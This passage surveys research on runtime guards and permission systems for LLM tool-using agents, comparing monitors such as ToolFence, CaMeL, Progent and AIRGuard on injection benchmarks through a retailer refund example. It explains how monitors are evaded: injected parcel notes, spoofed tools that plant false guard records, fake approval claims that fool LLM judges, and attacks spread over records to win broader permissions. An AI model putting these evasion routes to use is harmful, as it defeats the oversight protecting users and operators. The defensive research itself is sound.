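An auditor could raise this score by flagging everything, so the researchers also measure Constant-Action Specificity (CAS), the share of harmless twins that the auditor accepts. As the auditor, GPT-4o-mini had a gain of $0.96 - 0.09 = 0.87$ and a CAS of 0.94. Four other models had gains between 0.79 and 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the most violations (97%) but accepted only 82% of the harmless twins.

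For the guards themselves, the main metric is residual risk, the share of risky workflows in which a violation remains after guard $g$ has acted:

$$\text{RR}(g) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tau \in D} v(g, \tau)$$

Here $D$ is the set of risky workflows, and $v(g, \tau)$ is 1 if the final call in workflow $\tau$ still violates the policy and 0 otherwise. The table separates 24 control cases, in which the call itself reveals the violation, from the 100 state-dependent cases.

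| Guard | Residual risk when the call reveals the violation | Residual risk in state-dependent cases | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rules for single steps | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rules with access to earlier steps (TrajRule) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| LLM judge | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
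| GuardAgent, which reasons about the trajectory | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

The paper also gives an overall residual risk for each guard, but those figures do not match a weighted average of the figures for the separate categories, so the state-dependent figures are safer to use.

#### From a log to a state

TrajRule had access to the earlier steps but still failed to prevent 92% of the state-dependent violations. The fact that decides a case may have to be worked out from the history. Suppose the retailer's log shows four refunds of $90, followed by a bank notice that one payment failed and a correction that assigned another to a different customer. The customer has received $180, but the log doesn't include that total. To work it out, a guard has to identify the relevant quantity, decide which entries affect it and apply the corrections, none of which is done by a rule that searches for suspicious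 words or familiar sequences.

Cong and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from reconstructing the state, not just from seeing more text. They report that an evaluator that read the whole history without producing a separate record of the state did not close the gap. They give no detection rate for it, so the size of the benefit from reconstruction is unclear. Some of the 0.87 gain also comes from the auditor's access to approval records and other context, since the evaluator that received only the call had neither the history nor this context.

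The benchmark's design favours large gains because it excludes violations that were visible in the final call or any single earlier step. The auditor is also the tool used to measure residual risk. Judged against human labels on the state-dependent cases, it detected 92% of the violations and accepted 92% of the safe cases.

The researchers also audited four weeks of records from an online retailer's marketing agent. Only 8% of outcomes violated the company's policy, but the residual risk was 0.61, partly because an action can break the policy before any harm occurs, for example when a draft campaign containing internal prices is ready to be sent outside the company. The State-Reconstruction Gain was 0.49, compared with 0.87 on the main benchmark, so earlier steps seem to matter in real workflows, but less than in cases designed to require them. The audit covered one company and did not block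 any calls.

Reconstruction by an LLM is also slower than updating a counter. The auditor took a median of 430 milliseconds per action and cost about $0.0028. A retailer could reasonably use fixed code for refund totals and reserve the LLM for facts that are harder to calculate, such as whether an edit goes beyond what the customer requested.

### A sensitive read followed by an external update

Cumulative violations often involve two tools that are safe when used separately. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes an agent that reads records with a database tool and then updates a project on GitHub. The paper's guard, also called ToolGuardian, admits each tool when it checks that tool on its own, and each call fits its own task. But the guard blocks the sequence because the database records could flow to an outside service.

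ToolGuardian does this with Answer Set Programming, in which a developer writes logical rules and a solver derives what follows from the facts. A suitable rule would block a call only if all three of these conditions hold: an earlier call read sensitive data, the proposed call sends data outside, and the task does not permit that flow. The same GitHub update could therefore run in a session that had not accessed the database.

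The test covered 20 scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. The complete rules gave the correct answer in all 20, as did an ordinary Python version of the policy. Without its rules about combinations, the Python version wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. It still answered the 12 single-call scenarios correctly, so a test limited to single calls would have missed the problem.

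These results show that a guard can implement such rules, but they do not show how many real combinations a developer would foresee. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, and they caution that the perfect scores do not measure how well the rules would cover a real deployment.

A rule based only on the order of calls can also block harmless actions, such as posting an unrelated software update on GitHub after reading customer records. To distinguish such a post from a leak, the guard has to determine whether it contains anything derived from those records.

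### What people notice when they approve a call

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) track where each file's contents came from and use this history to help people decide whether to approve a call. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval request that shows only the call gives the user little reason to refuse.

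Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), records each event and updates its state as

$$S_t = F(S_{t-1}, e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the latest event and $F$ is the update rule. When the agent creates a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the system preserves the ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of every input:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}_t(z_i)$$

The report therefore stays linked to the raw invoice rows after the agent renames or converts it. This rule may link a file to data it doesn't contain, but it avoids silently losing track of a sensitive source. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor classifies the call as allowed, a violation or unknown, meaning the recorded evidence is incomplete.

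#### How much the record contributes

The researchers tested the monitor, without human reviewers, on 120 calls that violated the user's policy. It detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. They then removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed to detecting the 80 cumulative violations in the set.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected |
| --- | --- |
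| Complete | 69 of 80 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 |
| Without cumulative state | 16 of 80 |
| With incomplete event records | 51 of 80 |

When the monitor blocked both violations and unknown cases, unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 malicious runs with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 with Qwen3-8B. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Blocking unknown cases stopped more harmless tasks when event records were incomplete, reducing their completion rate to 76.7%. The test used small models and only 24 pairs of attack and harmless templates, so the exact rates may not apply to other agents.

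#### The approval experiment

In the human study, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions with one of four interfaces. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the call | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
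| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

CCL showed the same facts as the full log, plus a sentence stating the combined effect of the proposed call and earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this sentence to the supporting events.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment for factors such as task type and length, CCL lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. CCL may well do better than the log, but the study is too small to establish this.

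People who saw the complete log still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. Like TrajRule, they had the relevant history but did not always work out what it implied. CCL's summary was no better when a violation depended on a connection through several steps. In those cases, each interface led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

This is a serious concern for NEXUS because its session record relies on the user's answer. A prompt that shows only the flagged call would leave out the reason for the warning. Real approvers may also do worse than the volunteers, since unsafe requests would probably be much rarer in ordinary use.

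### What a monitor can enforce

Rules that depend on earlier access are much older than LLM agents. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule for consultants who work with competing companies. A consultant may initially read the files of either of two banks, but after reading one bank's confidential files may no longer read the other's. The consultant's earlier access is the only reason for the refusal, since the second bank's files and the consultant's job and credentials are unchanged.

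Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, developed a general model for such rules, called a security automaton. The automaton has a set of states, each with a list of allowed actions. An allowed action moves it to the next state. If the program attempts any other action, the monitor stops the program. For the Chinese Wall policy, reading the first bank's files moves the automaton into a state where reading the second bank's files is no longer allowed.

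Monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps and that nothing later can undo. The $300 refund limit is a safety property because the fourth $90 refund breaks it immediately. They cannot enforce a rule that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation email, because the email could still come at any later point. The retailer could instead block a second refund until the agent has confirmed the first, which a monitor can enforce.

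#### Certified runtime safety

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to LLM agents. He requires a guard to be sound, so that no forbidden sequence ever runs, and transparent, so that the guard never changes or blocks a call in a permitted sequence. A fixed-rule guard can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the guard's memory can distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones. One of his examples is close to the retailer's refund rule:

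$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c$$

Here $k$ is the recipient, $w$ is the day, $v$ is the proposed payment and $c$ is the daily limit. The guard needs one running total for each recipient and day.

This result assumes that the guard receives correct facts, including the date from a trusted clock. An amount is easy to read, but whether an email contains personal data may require an LLM judge that makes mistakes. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability $\beta$, the chance that at least one of $H$ attempts gets through is

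$$R = 1 - (1 - \beta)^H$$

If a guard has a miss rate of 5%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the guard. Ending the session after the third refusal lowers that chance to about 14%. The refusal count must carry over to new sessions, or the attacker can start again. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the next attempt.

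Ray also studies whether a developer can guarantee a low miss rate by setting the judge's threshold on known violations. The guarantee holds on average if those violations are representative of the ones the guard will meet, but it may require the guard to block everything. This happened with all 23 judges he tested when the target miss rate was 5%. The test used only 132 short instructions, not full tool calls, so judges with more context might do better.

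An attacker can also undermine the guarantee by changing the text that the judge reads. At a fixed threshold, adding a short false claim of approval raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

A block can also change what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a guard based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The guard prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. For a guard based on a 3-billion-parameter model, the counts were 34 and five, but that guard intervened on 78% of calls in a larger test. Scoring old logs doesn't show how the agent will respond to a refusal, so developers need to run the agent with the guard in place.

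### When a spoofed tool creates a false record

When a guard keeps a session record, tool-name spoofing can also affect later calls. Suppose provider B describes a tool as returning only a delivery status, but the tool also returns the customer's address and telephone number. The guard classifies the tool's results by this false description.

| Step | What happens | What the guard records |
| --- | --- | --- |
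| 1 | The agent calls the tool and receives the customer's personal data | A harmless read of delivery data |
| 2 | The agent includes the data in a delivery report | A report made from delivery data |
| 3 | The agent asks to email the report to an outside company | An outgoing report without personal data |

The third call can use provider A's real email tool, with the correct name and trusted identifier. The guard may allow it because the false entry from the first step makes the report look harmless. A check of the report's text might detect the address, but a guard that relied on the session record would miss it.

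Let $S$ be the true state and $\hat{S}$ the recorded one. If $P$ is the policy and $a$ is the proposed call, the error matters when

$$P(S, a) = \text{Block} \quad \text{but} \quad P(\hat{S}, a) = \text{Allow}$$

A false label affects only the guard's decision about that tool's own call unless the guard keeps session state, in which case every later decision that uses the false entry may also be wrong. The error can also block legitimate work. For instance, if a tool reports a refund that never happened, the guard may refuse a later refund that the customer is owed.

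NEXUS is exposed to this problem because it uses the properties listed for each tool in the plan. For two outside benchmarks, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues inferred these properties from keyword tables, so a misleading name could have produced a misleading record. They exclude compromised tools from their threat model. The CCL experiments assume the attacker cannot alter the event recorder.

The closest evidence comes from CCL's test with incomplete records, where the monitor detected 51 cumulative violations instead of 69. A false entry could be worse than a missing one. When CCL detects a gap, it can return "unknown", and a cautious guard then blocks the call. A false entry leaves no gap to detect, so the monitor may classify the call as allowed.

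Recording each event under the tool's trusted identifier prevents a call to provider B's tool from being logged as a call to provider A's. The guard should take the tool's properties from the retailer's review, not from provider B's annotations. Calling a remote tool sends its arguments to the provider's server, so the guard can record that they have left the retailer, however the provider describes the tool. The guard can treat the results as both sensitive and untrusted until someone has reviewed them.

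A tool's behaviour is better evidence than its description. Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. With descriptions alone, ToolGuardian's logical rules rejected five tools from each group. With evidence from system calls and trial runs, they rejected six malicious tools and admitted all the harmless ones, though with restrictions. Trial runs can still miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

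The guard should also keep the original events, so it can recalculate the state if a label turns out to be false. In the delivery example, it would reclassify the first result as personal data and update the report made from it. It should hold any call that depends on those entries until it finishes recalculating. This can't recall an email already sent, but it can stop the agent from sending the same report to anyone else.

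## Setting the limits of privilege before the task starts

A guard with a session record has to recognize an escalation while it is happening. Alternatively, a host can decide at the start which calls a task may need and refuse all others. The permitted calls form a ceiling on the agent's privilege. If $C$ is the set of calls within the ceiling, the guard allows a proposed call $a$ only if

$$a \in C$$

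When a customer asks where her parcel is, for instance, the limits can allow the agent to use the parcel tracker and reply to her own address, but not to issue refunds. The guard then blocks a refund on any turn, without having to determine whether a stranger's note, a poisoned tool description or the agent's own mistake led to the call. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the permissions its current task needs.

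The host has to set the privilege limit before the agent reads any text an outsider could have written. It therefore starts from the authenticated request, which is the message the host itself received from a user whose identity it has checked.

### Offering a tool and permitting a call

A list of allowed tools doesn't limit an agent's privilege enough, because an agent that has a refund tool can try it with any order and any amount. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gates, which decide which tools the agent can use at all, from per-call authorization, which decides whether the agent may make a particular call, with its actual arguments, for this user in this session. Checking the format of the arguments can't replace per-call authorization, because an attacker's account number can be as well formed as the customer's.

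The paper audits the public source code of two agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to payment functions. All three provide a capability gate, but by default none of them checks a call's argument values against a policy and blocks the call if they fail. Stripe's toolkit restricts which actions an agent can take, and the operator can limit the key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

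In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code carried out a call that changed the shop's payout account to an unapproved one. Some applications built on these frameworks may not have the fault, because developers can add their own check. The audit did not cover live services or Stripe's remote MCP server.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules that the operator wrote in advance:

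- The policy must list the tool.
- Restricted arguments, such as a destination account, must have approved values.
- A payment must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
- A call that changes something must carry a trusted key that prevents the same operation from running twice, if the policy requires one.
- ScopeGate blocks everything else, including any call that causes an error in the check.

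An early version of the payment rule blocked amounts greater than the limit. The special value "not a number" is not greater than anything, so it passed. The corrected rule blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from an LLM attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten harmless test cases. These are small tests by the system's own author, but they suggest that the basic check works.

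ScopeGate's rules don't depend on what the user asked for, so if the retailer's agent may issue refunds at all, ScopeGate can allow one even when the customer asked only about a delivery. A tighter limit on the agent's privileges has to depend on the request.

### From a request to a set of permissions

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a guard that does this in five steps:

1. The host keeps its own reviewed list of tools, with each tool's identity, arguments and effect, such as reading, communicating or paying. A provider's description can influence the agent but cannot change this list.
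2. An LLM separate from the agent receives the authenticated request and the reviewed list. It writes the permissions that the task needs.
3. The agent proposes a call, and a monitor made of fixed code compares it with the permissions.
4. If the call fits, the monitor reserves one use of the permission and dispatches the call. If the call breaks the terms of a permission, the monitor blocks it.
5. If no permission covers the call, a separate LLM judge can add one. The agent must then propose the call again, and the monitor checks it like any other.

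Each permission names a tool and its effect, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it, and a budget of uses. It also states where each argument must come from. The monitor can require an exact value from the request or a trusted record, or a value that a named tool returned during the session. It leaves the agent free to choose arguments that carry no authority. A call $c$ passes under a permission $\gamma$ only if all four conditions hold:

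$$g(c, \gamma, \mu_t) = \text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa_\gamma > 0)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the monitor's current state, BindOK means that every argument has a permitted source, and $\kappa_\gamma$ is the number of uses left. The researchers describe the state as a Petri net, a model in which a step can occur only when the required tokens are in place. An approved permission creates a token, but a tool result never does.

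For example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and hostile text suggests paying the same amount to another account. The tool, effect and amount are all correct, but BindOK fails because the recipient did not come from the bill.

#### Results and the comparison with CaMeL

Li, Cao and Xiao compared ToolFence with 11 other defences, including CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. In CaMeL, one LLM turns the trusted request into a program, and a restricted interpreter runs it. Another LLM extracts values from untrusted text, and the interpreter tracks where each value came from. The table gives the results with Qwen3-max as the agent.

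| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: CaMeL | Attack success: ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Ordinary tasks completed: CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: ToolFence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
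| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

On 200 AgentDojo runs, an undefended agent took 6.31 seconds on average. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times as long, and CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, or 12.95 times as long. CaMeL is slower because it repeatedly calls an LLM to write and repair its programs, whereas ToolFence handles most calls with fixed code. But the ToolFence researchers adapted CaMeL to their own test system, and CaMeL's designers might have got better results from it.

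Much of the protection comes from the argument rules. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% in a test on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3-70B.

AgentLAB is the most relevant benchmark for multi-turn escalation, and ToolFence did worst there. Of the other two models tested on it, attacks succeeded 38.3% of the time with Llama 3.3-70B and 20.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. The attacks had been prepared in advance against a different model, so an attacker who adapted to ToolFence might succeed more often.

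### Who writes the policy

Other designs differ mainly in who sets the limits. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses an LLM to derive them from the request. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, in which the operator sets them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy that hides forbidden tools from the model. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits from both the user's task and the operator's policy.

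| System | Who writes the policy | What the check reads | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolFence | An LLM, from the request and the host's tool list | Tool, effect, argument sources, stage and uses left | Attacks that look like part of the task, and permissions that the judge makes too broad |
| Progent | An LLM, from the request and later tool results | Tool name and arguments | Harmful calls within the policy, and mistaken approvals |
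| Open Agent Passport | The operator | The call and the agent's signed limits | Small calls that together exceed a limit |
| AIRGuard | The operator, with task limits that the guard derives from the request | Action, target, expected effect, trust in the sources and earlier steps | Risks that the guard doesn't recognize |
| Tool-hiding proxy | The operator, for each agent role | The agent's role and the tool's category | Harmful arguments to a permitted tool |

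The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, because a model can name a tool that was never on its list. In 200 adversarial requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool 68.5% of the time when all the tools were visible. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to 11.5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the list reduced the rate only from 48.5% to 37.0%. With the proxy, the rate was zero for every model, which follows from the design.

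These figures probably overstate the danger because the models had to choose a tool. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Even with the forbidden tools hidden, Llama 3.1 8B called a permitted tool in 71 cases. Hiding some tools therefore doesn't stop an agent from misusing the rest.

The Open Agent Passport is a signed record of an agent's permissions and limits. Uchibeke's company tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy. But the paper describes the strictest policy as granting no capabilities and setting a $0 limit, so the result mainly confirms that the software enforced it. A retailer would need evidence about a policy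 that still let the agent do useful work.

The passport also evaluates each call independently. The paper's example passport includes a daily cap, but a guard can't enforce it without a running total. Uchibeke acknowledges that several small transfers could exceed a combined limit, and says a draft of the next version adds totals.

AIRGuard records who granted each permission, to whom, for which targets and for how long. A single step may narrow the task's authority but not widen it. If a call isn't clearly safe, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect a script or run the action in a sandbox instead of blocking it. On DTAP-150, a set of office and technical tasks with MCP tools, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18% to 6%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 94% to 76%.

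Qin and colleagues tried putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate fell only from 22% to 17%, compared with 4% for the full guard. On a second benchmark, 17 attacks on two GPT models succeeded despite the full guard, 11 of them because AIRGuard did not flag the decisive action as risky.

#### Can a model set its own limits?

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly. Injected text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy meant to stop it. ToolFence and Progent don't follow this rule, since an LLM writes their policies. The LLM writes the initial policy before it reads any outside text, which keeps injected instructions away from it, but it can still misunderstand the request.

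A policy from the operator avoids this error, but it has to allow everything that any customer might legitimately need. A host can combine the two. If $C_o$ is the operator's ceiling and $C_r$ is the ceiling derived from the request, the agent may make only the calls in both:

$$C = C_o \cap C_r$$

A mistake by the LLM then cannot give the agent more than the operator allows.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to company data. The data's owner sets the maximum privilege, and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce it. The paper's guard also removes protected records and fields from tool results before the agent reads them.

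The evaluation covered 3,621 trials with four models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, the guard reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of tasks fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the tasks completed without the guard had involved a failure. The share completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points.

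### When a task needs more than anyone foresaw

Suppose the customer's refund fails because her card has expired, and the agent needs a tool that issues store credit. Her request didn't mention store credit, so the ceiling excludes that tool. Refusing every such addition is safe, but the agent completes fewer tasks. In the Llama 3.3-70B test, removing ToolFence's judge barely changed the attack success rate (from 5.1% to 4.8%), but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

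If permissions can be added, an attacker can try to make a wider permission look necessary instead of trying to get a forbidden call past the monitor. Li, Cao and Xiao report that attackers can do this by spreading instructions over several records, so that a malicious action resembles a required step. The judge may then approve a permission that is too broad.

#### Separating additions from reductions

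Progent reduces the number of decisions that need approval. After each tool result, an LLM may propose a revised policy $P'$ to replace the current policy $P$. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, then checks whether

$$P' \subseteq P$$

A change from $P$ to $P'$ takes effect automatically if $P$ already allowed every call that $P'$ allows. Limiting messages to one recipient therefore takes effect automatically, while adding an email tool needs approval. A change that removes one tool and adds another should also need approval, because it allows at least one new call.

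*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its policy. In Progent's current version, a misled LLM can still propose a looser policy, but it takes effect only after approval. This protection depends on the approver, and one of Progent's settings approves every expansion automatically.

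On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but the share of tasks interrupted could be higher. If each task had five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would be interrupted at least once.

#### Who may approve

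The agent can't approve its own request, and a tool result can't count as approval. In the retailer's case, the customer shouldn't be able to approve a refund above $100 either, because the policy reserves that decision for a manager. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and it covers exactly the call that runs.

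An approver's decisions also depend on the text it reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automatic approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description of the call, and 98% when they read one that trusted software generated from the call itself. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study included no human approvers.

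An approver shouldn't be able to allow anything beyond the limit the operator has set. In Millstone and colleagues' design, an approval can release a call that the guard has held, but it cannot reverse a refusal by the data's owner. If nobody answers in time, the held call expires and the guard refuses it.

#### How long an approval should last

An attacker can still use an approval that names only a tool long after the original need for it has passed. Li, Cao and Xiao measured this with 551 recorded proposals, some legitimate and some not. The table shows how many unauthorized proposals the monitor accepted as the approvals became more specific.

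| What the grant specifies | Accepted on AgentDojo's banking tasks | Accepted on Agent Security Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| Tool and argument sources | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Tool, argument sources and stage | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Tool, argument sources, stage and number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% |

The monitor accepted every legitimate proposal at all four levels. The large reductions in the last two rows are partly due to the test cases, since the researchers deliberately added proposals that came at the wrong stage or reused an exhausted grant. Even so, the results are a good reason to limit when and how often an agent can use a permission.

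*AgentCap* (2026) puts these limits in a short-lived token, which specifies the action, resource, session, expiry time and number of calls. The agent must also declare a purpose from an approved list for each call. This declaration is weak evidence, since an attacker who steers the agent may be able to steer the declaration too.

When grants are short, agents have to request permission more often. Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing additional authority only when a specific action needs it, which suits agents whose tasks are hard to predict. ToolFence limits the extra work by storing the kinds of permission its judge has approved and reusing them in later sessions with new values. In the Llama 3.3-70B test, this cut judge calls from 1.8 to 0.9 per task without raising the attack success rate. But reusing approvals could carry a mistaken one into later tasks.

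If the retailer sends every request to a person, customers have to wait. It would make sense to let a judge decide on additional reads and keep human approval for payments, new recipients and deletions.

### The ceiling in the retailer's case

When the customer reports a broken lamp and asks for her $40 back, the host might derive these permissions:

| Permitted call | Source of the arguments | Uses |
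| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the customer | The account she has signed in to | No fixed limit |
| Refund an order | The order number from her request, if the order is hers, and the amount from the order record, up to $100 | One |
| Send an email | The address from her account, with text that the agent writes | One |

The amount comes from the order record because the customer doesn't have authority over the retailer's money. In most of the tests above, the agent works for the user, so the user's request is a reasonable source of authority. Here, the customer's request doesn't establish what she is owed. Li, Cao and Xiao found a similar limit in the grant test. All five unauthorized proposals that the strictest setting accepted came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

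This ceiling stops some attacks, but others fit inside it:

| Attack | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A parcel note asks the agent to email the customer's details to an outsider | Stopped | The address must come from her account |
| The model calls provider B's copy of the email tool | Stopped | The permission names the trusted identifier of provider A's tool |
| A parcel note prompts a second refund on the same order | Stopped | The refund permission has one use |
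| The customer falsely claims that the lamp was broken | Allowed | The refund matches her request and the order |
| A parcel note leads the agent to put a misleading link in its reply to the customer | Allowed | The agent may choose the text |
| The customer asks for five $90 refunds in separate conversations | Allowed | Each conversation starts with a new ceiling |

The retailer can stop the last attack with a running total that carries over between conversations. It could address the misleading link by restricting replies to links from an approved list. The false claim is harder to stop because the guard has no evidence about the lamp, so the retailer may have to ask for a photograph or accept some losses.

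If the host derives new permissions from every message in a long conversation, a customer can expand her permissions by asking for more. Each message is authentic, so checking its origin doesn't help. Only the operator's ceiling then limits what she can obtain, and the retailer has to set it assuming that some customers will ask for everything it allows.
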